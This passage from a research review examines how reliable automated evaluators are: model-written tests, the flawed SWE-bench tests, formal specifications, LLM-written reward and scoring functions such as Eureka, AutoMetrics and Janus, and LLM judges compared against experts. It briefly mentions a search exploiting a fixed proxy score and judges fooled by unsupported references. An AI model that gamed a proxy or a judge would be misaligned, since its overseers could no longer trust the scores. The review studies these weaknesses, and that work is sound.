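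Ma and colleagues found that test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed many more bugs in human code than in model code. This matters less if the evaluator will only score programs by similar models, but even then, incorrect programs often pass. LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, runs model-written inputs through reference solutions to get its expected outputs. Ma and colleagues took model solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and resubmitted them to LeetCode, where 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems failed.

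Most of these numbers come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, and stronger models write better tests. In a comparison on 500 AtCoder problems, 84% of the programs that passed GPT-4o's tests at the hardest level were correct, compared with 93% for Claude 4 Sonnet's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet still had human solutions to work from, so this result doesn't show how much better models have become at writing tests without them.

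Better tests also seem to make better training signals. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on the same problems using either HardTests or an older set of tests, TACO. The share of 105 new problems the model could solve within ten attempts rose from 56% to 65% with HardTests, but only to 57% with TACO. First-attempt success barely changed with either set.

### Strengthening the tests of real software

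SWE-bench is closer to ordinary programming than competition problems, which are short and precisely worded. It collects reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects, gives a coding agent the issue and the codebase, and checks the agent's patch with the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that human annotators screened.

A test writer can compare a patch's behavior with that of the developers' fix. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches. Whenever a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. In one issue, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test covered only data missing from both. One agent's patch passed that test but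 crashed when a value was missing from just one input.

The extra tests exposed weak test suites for 26 of the 500 Verified problems. On those problems, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed (15.7%) were wrong. This figure covers only problems where the researchers had found a gap, so it doesn't give the rate for the whole benchmark. They also found that the script for reading the test logs had misread some results, which caused 79 wrong patches to be counted as passes.

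*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched for gaps more aggressively. It first writes tests for lines that the fix affects and the existing tests never run. Then a model writes deliberately faulty patches that still pass, and three LLMs vote on whether each patch is equivalent to the human fix. If a faulty patch passes, the method adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, it loosens the test that rejected the patch.

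The new tests covered half of the Verified problems and rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

Some of those rejections may be wrong, because the new tests can be too strict. In one example, Django's developers changed how the framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program, and their fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a numeric password and rejects them. Crashing on a numeric password is a real defect, but the only change requested in the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, is the new way of passing the password. A developer might reasonably have assumed that passwords are text.

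### The human baseline

People wrote the original SWE-bench tests, so flaws in them give a baseline for judging tests written by models. When OpenAI created the 500-problem Verified subset, 93 professional developers checked that the tests were fair and the issues clear. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, but even if none of those were flawed, the roughly 82 flawed problems would make up 16% of the subset. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had confidently put the share at 5% to 10%. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to be broken.

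People wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, so using them to judge every possible fix produces two kinds of error. The tests can pass an agent's wrong patch because they don't cover the mistake, or fail a correct patch because it differs from the original fix in some detail they check.

Even a fair test may measure something other than what the user wants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects whether they would merge 296 patches written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To allow for inconsistency among reviewers, METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

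After adjusting for that baseline, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The average model's merge rate was about 24 percentage points below its test score. Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches in the second group are false passes for anyone who uses the score to predict whether a patch is ready to merge, though they are not test failures in the narrow sense, because the tests were not written to measure style.

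The study may also overstate the gap, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate as high as 19%. OpenAI also picked the problems where unfair tests were most likely to show up, and it looked for tests that could reject a correct solution. A test can have that flaw even if every patch it has rejected so far was wrong.

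### Formal specifications

A test suite tries a limited number of inputs. A formal specification describes in logic what a program must do on all of them, and a proof checker can then confirm that the program does it. The specification has a precondition $P$, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition $Q$, which defines what must be true of the output. The checker establishes

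$$\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\},$$

meaning that whenever program $C$ starts from an input satisfying $P$ and finishes, its output satisfies $Q$.

The checker is exact, but the postcondition $Q$ may not capture what the author meant. Suppose a model specifies a sorting program by requiring only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof that it does is valid. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. The precondition $P$ can also be wrong. If no input can satisfy it, every program meets the specification.

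*VerusEval* (2026), a benchmark of specifications for programs in the Rust language, reports a similar case in which a generated specification required the returned list to have the minimum length but didn't require it to belong to the set $S$. A program could return a list from outside $S$ and still satisfy the specification.

A specification that is too weak causes false passes, and one that is too strict causes false fails. Researchers use "sound" and "complete" for the absence of these faults, but they disagree about which word refers to which fault. *VerusEval* calls a specification sound if it accepts no wrong outputs, whereas *VeriContest* (2026), another Rust benchmark, calls this property completeness. Published rates with the same name may therefore measure different properties, so comparing them requires checking the definitions first.

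*VeriContest* finds weak specifications by testing them on outputs known to be wrong. It asks a model for plausible but flawed versions of each program, collects their wrong outputs, and translates the postcondition into ordinary code that can run on them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The original specification did not require any other answer to be non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8 as positions. *SpecRL* (2026) uses wrong outputs in training to reward a model for writing stronger specifications.

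This method relies on a finite set of examples and on someone knowing which outputs are wrong, the two things specifications were supposed to avoid. The proof covers every input, but the evidence that the specification is right comes from those examples. In *VeriContest*, a verified reference program supplies the right answers. A new task has no such program, so an expert has to read the specification and judge whether it is complete enough.

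How often models complete proofs is a poor guide to whether their specifications are right. VERINA, a benchmark in the proof language Lean, asks for code, a specification and a proof. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) cites a best result on VERINA of 4.9% of tasks proved in one attempt without compiler feedback. It also cites an open model that proves 90.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, with feedback and up to 32 attempts. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither figure measures how often a model-written specification matches the intended behaviour.

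In Jain and colleagues' own system, people specify the property to prove, such as a guaranteed docking time for a spacecraft, and the mathematical form of the controller. A language model then proposes numbers for the controller and for a certificate, a function that shows the property holds. On the docking problem, an exact check takes milliseconds, so it can run on every candidate. In a controlled experiment, searches that kept certified candidates found new certified designs in every run, while those that didn't found none. Later attempts to certify the controllers from the second group succeeded for only 2 of 9,399.

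This shows that an exact checker can guide a search well once people have decided what to prove. But as Jain and colleagues put it, the checker "cannot check intent". They also tested controllers for pursuing a moving target, and the ranking of the best designs changed when they changed how they approximated the spacecraft's motion in time steps. Each proof remained valid for the equations it was written for, but an engineer still has to decide which equations describe a real spacecraft well enough.

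## Scoring functions written by models and selected against real results

A test or a proof can settle whether a program is correct, but an engineer comparing two valid battery charging schedules needs to know which is better. A language model can write twenty scoring functions for this in a few minutes. They may all look sensible and still rank the schedules differently, because one penalises heat heavily and another ignores it.

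Researchers have a model write several scoring programs, choose among them or weight them using another source of information, and then use the resulting scores to guide the search. The reliability of the final score depends mostly on the selection step, which can remove only the mistakes that show up in that information.

### Selection by task success

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, applied this pattern to simulated robots that learn by trial and error. A reward function scores the robot's behaviour at each moment, and training adjusts the controller to earn more reward. Task success alone makes a poor reward. A robot hand that moves at random almost never spins a pen, so it gets no hint about which movements were nearly right. Engineers usually add partial credit by hand, after a lot of experimenting. In Eureka, GPT-4 writes it:

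1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Each reward function trains its own controller in the simulator.
3. A fitness function $F$, which comes with the task, scores each trained controller, for example by whether it completes the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a log of how each of its terms and the fitness changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.
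5. The loop runs for five rounds.

The researchers ran this search five times per task, which comes to 400 training runs. That was practical because their simulator runs on graphics processors and can speed up training by up to a thousand times.

Eureka's reward functions matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. The paper's abstract says they outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure appears to include ties. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores, without the log in step 4, the average result on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%, probably because a low score doesn't show which term of the reward is at fault. Two rounds of 16 attempts also did better than a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

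Most of the successful reward functions correlated only weakly with the experts' reward functions, and a few that correlated negatively did much better than the experts'. The researchers selected reward functions by $F$. Selecting them by agreement with the experts' would probably have discarded some of the best ones.

But $F$ is already an automated evaluator. Eureka turns a correct but uninformative score into one that a robot can learn from, and it can't detect anything that $F$ leaves out. In one experiment, people watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. The new controller ran a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

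A successor called REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, has a model combine them, and uses human feedback as the fitness score for selection, according to *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues group Eureka and a later reward-search method, LaRes (2025), with work that adapts rewards or opponents, rather than with work that approximates a fixed, resource-intensive objective.

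### Selection by human labels

When a task has no fitness function, people can rate a sample of outputs, and those ratings can be used to select scoring functions. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with fewer than 100 ratings per task. A model reads the task and some rated examples, then writes 17 metrics. These are mostly prompts for an LLM judge, such as a single criterion or a rubric, so they are programs only in a loose sense. A retrieval step adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics and keeps the 30 that look most relevant. A regression then weights each metric, and a second regression sets the final weights for the top five.

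The regression is partial least squares with one component. If $X$ holds the standardised scores of every metric on every rated output and $y$ holds the human ratings, it finds

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2.$$

In effect, each metric's weight is proportional to how strongly its scores vary with the ratings. This works even when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings, which would make an ordinary regression unreliable, but a metric that matches the ratings by chance also gets a large weight. If 30 metrics were all useless and unrelated to one another, the strongest correlation between any of them and the ratings would typically be around 0.4 in absolute value with 37 ratings, and about 0.26 with 80.

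Ryan and colleagues measure success with Kendall's $\tau$. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs of outputs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it reverses. The table compares AutoMetrics with a single LLM judge given the same instructions as the human raters.

| What people rated | Judge (GPT-4o-mini) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) | Judge (Qwen3-32B) | AutoMetrics (Qwen3-32B) |
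|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completions | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics does better in nine of the ten comparisons, though several of the gaps are within the margin of error. All the correlations are low. A $\tau$ of 0.316 for simplified sentences means that about 66% of pairs are ranked correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

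AutoMetrics did no better than chance in one case, travel plans scored with GPT-4o-mini. That task had the smallest training set, 37 ratings, and Ryan and colleagues suspect that with so few ratings, existing metrics matched them by accident. On their development data, using only newly written metrics raised the travel-plan correlation from 0.329 to 0.433, and they now recommend using only new metrics when there are fewer than 80 ratings. On the three larger datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings.

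Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics to improve an airline customer-service agent. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 training tasks, scored the runs with the benchmark's exact check, and had AutoMetrics learn to predict those scores. An optimiser then improved the agent's prompts using only the learned metrics. The agent's success rate on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the exact check. The margins of error are 6 and 11 points, so the learned metrics and the exact check may be equally good. This test was also easier than most users would face, because it started from 200 error-free labels. Even so, two of the five metrics the regression chose had negative weights, and the system dropped them. Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics learned from so few tasks can pick up quirks of the data, and they want a domain expert to check them.

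Human labels can also go into writing the scoring code itself. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, study search engines, which researchers evaluate by having trained assessors grade how relevant each document is to a query. Their system, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three Python programs for each query. Each program answers four yes-or-no questions about a document: whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade from 0 to 3, and the document's label is the mean of the three grades, rounded down because single programs tend to grade too high:

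$$\ell(d) = \left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{3}\left(g_1(d)+g_2(d)+g_3(d)\right) \right\rfloor.$$

For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for a founding word and either 1865 or 1878 in the same sentence. A passage that gives 1878 as the year the organisation took its name, but doesn't give a founding date, got grades of 1, 0 and 1, so its label was 0, the same as the human assessor's. The model supplied both years itself, and anyone reading the code can check them.

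The programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query to write and nothing in model fees to run. On three collections of queries, they agreed with the assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it read the documents. However, Agichtein and colleagues had used two of those collections to develop their prompts and the third as a pilot. In a second version, the model that writes the program also sees up to 16 graded documents for the query. On all seven collections, this version beat small classifiers trained for each query on the same labels. It either beat the LLM judges or came within about 0.05 of them on a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The researchers chose equal numbers of documents from each grade, which a user who doesn't yet know the grades could not do exactly.

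Selecting scoring functions by human labels filters out those that disagree with the raters on the kinds of outputs they rated, but it can't detect mistakes the raters also make or mistakes that appear only on outputs unlike those in the sample.

### Selection by agreement and by model votes

*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) uses no human labels. GPT-4o writes 52 programs that score a chatbot's reply on qualities such as structure, relevance, readability and safety. Some are crude, such as those that count headings and words like "therefore" and give higher scores for more of them. Every program votes on which of two replies is better. A statistical method called weak supervision then weights the votes by each program's reliability, which it estimates from how often the program agrees with the others.

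Shared errors undermine this method, just as they undermine repeated votes by one judge. If most of the programs reward length, they will agree about long replies, and the method will rate them as reliable because they agree.

The programs cost about five cents to write, whereas having GPT-4o judge one set of 59,928 comparisons would cost an estimated $184. The programs were also less vulnerable to some tricks that work on LLM judges. Adding unsupported references to a reply made it win only 3% of the time, compared with 81% under a small LLM judge, because references added nothing to a reply's score in the programs.

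The programs were much less accurate than an LLM judge. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on the programs' verdicts and an identical one on the LLM judge's verdicts, then tested both on pairs of replies where one is known to be better. Across three training sets and several test sets, the model trained on the programs' verdicts scored lower in nine of eleven comparisons, often by more than 10 percentage points. The two comparisons where it scored higher were both in a category the paper highlights, difficult chat questions. In one of them the scores were 40.6% and 38.4%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

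In MEMENTO, a language model makes the selection by vote. Sygkounas and colleagues have GPT-5.2 write programs that control a robot. In one task, a simulated arm must move a tower of four cubes between containers without placing a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, an agent in a simulated kitchen must put an apple in the microwave, switch it on, and put the bread in the fridge. Success at either task can be checked exactly, but early attempts all fail, so the search needs partial credit.

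Before the search starts, the first control program runs ten times. GPT-5.2 writes eight evaluators, and each scores the same ten runs. In ten separate calls, a model compares the evaluators, their outputs and the program's true success rate, and votes for the best evaluator. GPT-5.2 then writes eight variations on the winner. After five rounds, the last winner stays fixed for the whole search.

The voters have almost no evidence about true quality. The success rate is the same for all eight evaluators because it describes the first control program. It can reveal an evaluator that gives high marks to a program that always fails, but if two evaluators both give that program low marks, it can't show which would better measure progress. The voters can also read the code and notice a missing criterion. But they have no examples of the mistakes that a control program makes only once it can stack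 three cubes, because the first program never gets that far. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the evaluator should be revised as later programs fail in new ways.

The winning evaluator for the cube task gives credit at every time step for approaching a cube (14%), lifting it (18%), carrying it (20%), placing it (20%) and building the tower in the right order (28%), with small adjustments for illegal stacks and jerky movement. The score for a whole run is

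$$f = 0.45\,P_{\text{average}} + 0.45\,P_{\text{best}} + 0.10\,R_{\text{final}},$$

where $P$ is the score at each time step and $R_{\text{final}}$ measures how complete the tower is at the end. The kitchen evaluator contains a harmless slip that five rounds of voting left in place. It guarantees a score of at least 0.90 when the apple, bread and microwave conditions all hold, but those conditions define full success, for which it guarantees 0.98 anyway.

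With these evaluators, the search produced control programs that succeeded in 97% of cube runs and every kitchen run. After some recalibration, the best cube program completed 9 of 10 trials on a physical robot. When a single unrevised evaluator guided the same search, no run succeeded on either task. This is good evidence that the five rounds improved the evaluator, although it comes from three random seeds per task. The researchers did not compare the votes with picking a variation at random in each round, so the results don't show whether voting helped choose better variations.

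Sygkounas and colleagues also report that the evaluators' scores correlated closely with the true success rates (Spearman correlations of 0.755 for the cubes and 0.801 for the kitchen). But whenever the exact check reports success, the cube evaluator sets the score to 1 and the kitchen evaluator raises it to at least 0.98, so part of the correlation is built in. The correlations also don't measure how well the evaluators rank programs that all fail, which is the harder question.

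### How Janus selects evaluators with costly measurements

Janus, a system by Liu and colleagues, is meant for problems where a true score exists but is hard to obtain. It evolves a population of candidate programs, such as charging schedules, alongside a population of evaluators that predict how well those programs will do.

Liu and colleagues argue that the usual approach, fitting a standard statistical model to existing measurements, works badly when measurements are few. Physical systems can change behaviour abruptly, and a general-purpose model can learn of the change only from the data, whereas a language model may have learned about such changes in training. To test this, they simulated many computers sending data to one receiver at the same moment and had each method predict the "knee", the number of senders at which the network starts to drop at least 0.5% of packets. Each method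 learned from 12 labelled simulations (four sender counts in each of three network settings) and then predicted the knee in eight new settings. Predictions from a formula written by an LLM were off by an average of 0.500 steps along the list of sender counts tested, compared with 2.125 steps for the best of five conventional models.

This case favours a language model because network congestion is a standard textbook subject. Liu and colleagues also did not include a formula written by a network engineer, which might have done as well.

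In Janus, the LLM supplies the structure of each evaluator, including its equations and conditions, and leaves some numbers open. Janus fits those numbers to an archive of real measurements, so it can update an evaluator without another call to the LLM. The archive holds the best candidates so far, recent ones, some that narrowly pass or fail the validity rules, and a varied selection of others. Janus then gives each fitted evaluator a score:

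$$F(e) = \lambda_R\,(1 - R_k) + \lambda_N\,N_k + \lambda_\rho\,\rho.$$

Here $R_k$ is the regret of the evaluator's top $k$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, $N_k$ is its NDCG, and $\rho$ is its rank correlation over the whole archive. The first two terms receive most of the weight. In the invented battery example from earlier, evaluator X had the higher rank correlation but missed the best schedule, which Y ranked first. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and regret divided by the range of lifetimes, X scores 0.77 and Y scores 0.86, so Janus would rank Y above X.

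Y's tendency to favour bad parents does less harm in Janus, which uses its evaluators only to decide which candidates to measure. A candidate can become a parent or count as the best so far only after a real evaluation, which replaces its predicted score. An overrated candidate therefore wastes only one measurement. An underrated candidate may never be measured, so Janus occasionally sends a new candidate straight to the real evaluator without ranking it.

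An evaluator may be accurate for one style of program and poor for another. Janus groups similar candidates into regions and keeps a separate credit for each evaluator $e$ in each region $r$:

$$F_{e,r} = (1-\alpha)\,F(e) + \alpha\,g_{e,r}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}.$$

The number $n$ counts the measured candidates in that region that the evaluator helped to promote. The term $g_{e,r}$ reflects how often those candidates were valid and beat the best so far, and by how much, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly this record outweighs the evaluator's overall score. For example, if an evaluator has an overall score of 0.8, $\kappa = 5$, and its first five measured promotions in a region give $g = 0.2$, its credit there falls to 0.5. One weakness is that improvements become rare late in any search, so even an accurate evaluator will lose credit, and a new one with no record may overtake it.

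The evaluators with the most credit in a region jointly predict each candidate's quality $\bar s$ and its chance of being valid $\bar p$. Janus chooses what to measure next by

$$a(x) = w_q\,\bar p\,\bar s + w_u\,\bar p\,\bar\sigma + w_n\,\eta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ grows with the evaluators' past errors and their disagreement about this candidate, and $\eta$ measures how unlike the existing programs it is. The last two terms spend some of the budget on candidates that may teach the evaluators something. Every result goes into the archive, and Janus regularly refits the evaluators so that they keep up with the search. Liu and colleagues show what can happen without such updates in a protein-design example, where a search exploited a fixed proxy.

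### How much real evaluation Janus saves

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that evolves only candidate programs and sends each one to the real evaluator. They counted how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | "Real" evaluator | Simple search | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of batteries | Battery model, 30 cycles at three temperatures, then a lifetime prediction | 82 | 32 | 61% |
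| Managing a network queue | Six 8-second packet simulations | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | Two-dimensional field simulation | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | Reaction equations in three scenarios | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 36 simulated periods of 180 days | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The mean reduction is 59.1%. The two largest reductions are weak evidence of learning from measurements, since three or five results are hardly enough to fit an evaluator, let alone choose between several. Those reductions probably come from the LLM's earlier training or from luck. The battery and queue tasks are better evidence because Janus had dozens of results. Janus also ended with a better program than the simple search did on all five tasks.

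Two other ways of predicting quality did worse. One was a conventional statistical model that compared candidates by the similarity of their code. On four of the five tasks, it finished behind the simple search, which makes no predictions. A misleading proxy can therefore be worse than no proxy, even when every winner has to pass a real evaluation. The other method had an LLM read up to 50 programs with measured scores and predict a new candidate's score directly. Its progress over the whole budget was lower than Janus's on every task, and it used about eight times as many tokens.

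The evaluators improved as they evolved. Liu and colleagues refitted the original evaluator and the best evolved one on the same measurements and had both rank 40 later candidates. NDCG for the top three rose from 0.688 to 0.970 for batteries, from 0.000 to 0.694 for network queues, and from 0.612 to 0.923 for the wavelength task. The battery evaluator had gained terms for peak temperature, the growth of a film that degrades the cell, and time spent nearly full. The wavelength evaluator predicted each part of the signal separately, so when the researchers changed how much each of the two wavelengths counted, they could reweight it without new measurements. The reweighted evaluator scored 0.959 on 36 new candidates.

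They then removed parts of the system one at a time on two tasks. The figures show the final improvement over the starting program.

| Version | Network queue | Wavelengths |
|---|---|---|
| Full Janus | 6.0% | 656% |
| Evaluators don't evolve | 5.2% | 430% |
| One evaluator instead of several | 5.1% | 341% |
| Selection by rank correlation alone | 5.8% | 405% |
| No credit updates during the search | 4.9% | 383% |

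Every removal of a part lowered the average, but each figure comes from only three runs, and the full system's result on the wavelength task varied by about 120 percentage points either way. The table is therefore better evidence for the design as a whole than for any ranking of its parts.

How well the method works also depends on the LLM. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Janus finished the battery task with a 363% improvement, compared with 288% for the simple search. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, Janus was behind for much of the run and finished only slightly ahead, at 206% compared with 188%. Janus uses about two to four times as many tokens as the simple search for each real evaluation. The extra tokens are trivial compared with a four-day battery test, but they could matter if an evaluation takes seconds.

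All five "real" evaluators in these experiments are simulations, and they take much less computation than the ones that motivate the paper. The battery task uses no physical cells, and its lifetime figure is predicted from early wear. In the network task, the controller reacts to a simplified model of the queue, and the packet simulator then replays its decisions. Liu and colleagues have therefore shown that Janus can predict the results of a detailed simulation and avoid many runs of it. Physical tests would be harder, because two identical cells can last for different times, and a good evaluator could lose credit because of one atypical cell.

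Janus is meant for tasks where the true score takes a lot of resources to obtain, and it still needs dozens of real results on most of these tasks. It can't help with questions such as what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. The archive would be empty, so evaluators would have to be chosen using human ratings or model votes.

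## Models as judges of quality

A short program can score a battery charging schedule, because the schedule is a list of numbers. Legal opinions, mathematical proofs and conversations with customers are harder to score with code, so developers often give them to an LLM judge. A judge is quick to set up, but it has no scoring code to inspect, so the evidence that it works comes mostly from comparing its grades with those of experts.

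### What a judge reads and returns

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The task, one answer and a scale | A number |
| Pairwise comparison | The task and two answers | The better answer, or a tie |
| Reference-based grading | The task, one answer and a correct solution | A number, or pass or fail |
| Rubric grading | The task, one answer and a list of criteria | A mark for each criterion, which a formula combines |
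| Panel | Any of the above, sent to several models or several times to one | A majority vote or an average |
| Agentic judge | The task and criteria, with tools for opening files or running code | Usually a verdict on each criterion |

Developers often combine these formats. The judge that Nagl and colleagues use for German law exams receives the exam question, an expert's reference solution and the answer, in that order. It marks the answer on ten dimensions, such as whether it identifies every legal issue and how well it applies the law to the facts. The marks add up to a score out of 100, which a table converts to the German scale of 0 to 18, where 50 points earn a 4, the lowest pass.

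Picking the better of two answers is often easier than scoring a single answer, but a comparison between two proofs picks a winner even when both are bad. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 50 candidates make 1,225 pairs.

A judge that is given a reference solution doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), each judge reads an olympiad-style problem, a correct solution and a candidate's solution, and returns 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, where 6 or 7 is a pass. Human graders failed 71.5% of the solutions, so a judge that failed every solution would agree with them 71.5% of the time. The paper therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

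Agentic judges are useful when the candidate is more than text. To grade a spreadsheet, for example, an agentic judge can open the file and recalculate the totals, while an ordinary judge receives only the text the developer extracted from it.

### A rubric applied to one answer

Suppose a student has to prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$, and writes: "$n^2+n=n(n+1)$. Since 3 × 4 = 12 and 10 × 11 = 110 are both even, the product is always even." With an invented seven-point rubric, a careful judge would mark the answer like this:

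| Criterion | Points available | Points given | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the expression as $n(n+1)$ | 2 | 2 | Done correctly |
| Shows that either $n$ or $n+1$ must be even | 3 | 0 | Gives two examples but no argument |
| Concludes that the product is even because one factor is | 2 | 0 | States the conclusion without this reason |

If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points and the judge awards a fraction $m_i$ of them, the score is

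$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

A lenient judge might award the last two points because the conclusion is true, which would double the score. A judge can also be too literal. Another student might point out that $n^2$ and $n$ are either both even or both odd, so their sum is always even. That proof is complete, but it could get no points under this rubric because it never uses $n(n+1)$.

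### How closely judges agree with experts

Several studies report how often a judge agrees with experts and how often experts agree with each other. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, trained a grader to choose the better of two pieces of work. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its agentic judge decides whether the work meets individual criteria. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) checks a judge's grades on a test of chatbot memory, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) has a judge compare answers about statutes with official ones. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four judges mark high-school maths exams.

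| What the judge does | Statistic | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better piece of professional work | Agreement | 66% | 71% |
| Marks factual criteria in professional work | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Grades a chatbot's memory answers | Agreement | 90.6% and 92.9% (two graders) | 92.7% |
| Checks answers about statutes | Cohen's kappa | 0.74 (calculated from the published error table) | 0.88 |
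| Marks students' maths | Same score | 25.9% to 37.9% (four judges) | 82% |

The first two rows use the same kind of agreement measure, so the difference between them comes largely from the question the judge has to answer. Experts often disagree about which of two reports is better, but rarely about whether a report contains a required figure. In *GDPval*, experts disagree with each other on 29% of comparisons, so much of the judge's 34% disagreement with them may be differences of opinion. In *MKA*, experts disagree on the criteria only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all of the judge's 3.8% disagreement with them must be its own mistakes. If each task had 20 such criteria and the mistakes were independent, the judge would get at least one wrong on 54% of tasks.

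These figures also don't cover everything a client might care about. *MKA* limited its expert comparison to factual, quantitative and structural requirements, leaving out matters of taste. *GDPval* does cover taste, but each of its comparisons took an expert more than an hour on average. An automated grader is therefore attractive, at least for a first look, even if it is five points less consistent than an expert.

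Having experts approve a judge's grades is a much easier test than comparing those grades with ones the experts give independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a model wrote the rubrics for business cases and a judge applied them. Human graders rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but when they scored the answers themselves, the Spearman correlation between their scores and the judge's was only 0.54. The human graders agreed with each other about as much, so the cases may leave room for different scores.

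#### Mathematics

Automatic graders for olympiad proofs do well at comparing systems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested one called ProofAutoGrader on 170 systems, and its scores correlated with experts' at 0.87. Errors on individual proofs can cancel out in a system's average, so this correlation is weaker evidence that any one grade is accurate. The paper recommends that people still verify individual results. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.93 for the autograder on the same benchmark, but warns that it can be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

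Even experts often disagree about how to grade research-level proofs. In *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders gave the same progress score, from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of comparisons and were within a point of each other in 89.6%. They agreed on whether the final result was correct 93.7% of the time, but on whether the logic was faulty only 66.7%. The second graders often knew the subject less well than the first, so these figures probably understate how often specialists would agree.

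Mao and colleagues found that model judges made large errors even on school maths, which should be easier to mark. The judges had a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each of the 224 student answers. When a second person re-marked 50 answers, the two human scores never differed by two points or more. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two points off on 26.3% of answers, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 48.7%. The researchers also examined 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro. In 26 of them, the student had made a calculation error, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about logical gaps, like the missing step in the proof above. The rest involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

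The same judges did better on answers that models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of the model-written answers and 37.7% of the students'. The researchers extracted more faulty passages from the model-written answers (328) than from the students' (278), but the models' mistakes were more alike, which may make them easier to recognise. Changing the surface style of the answers did not close the gap in the judges' accuracy.

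#### Law

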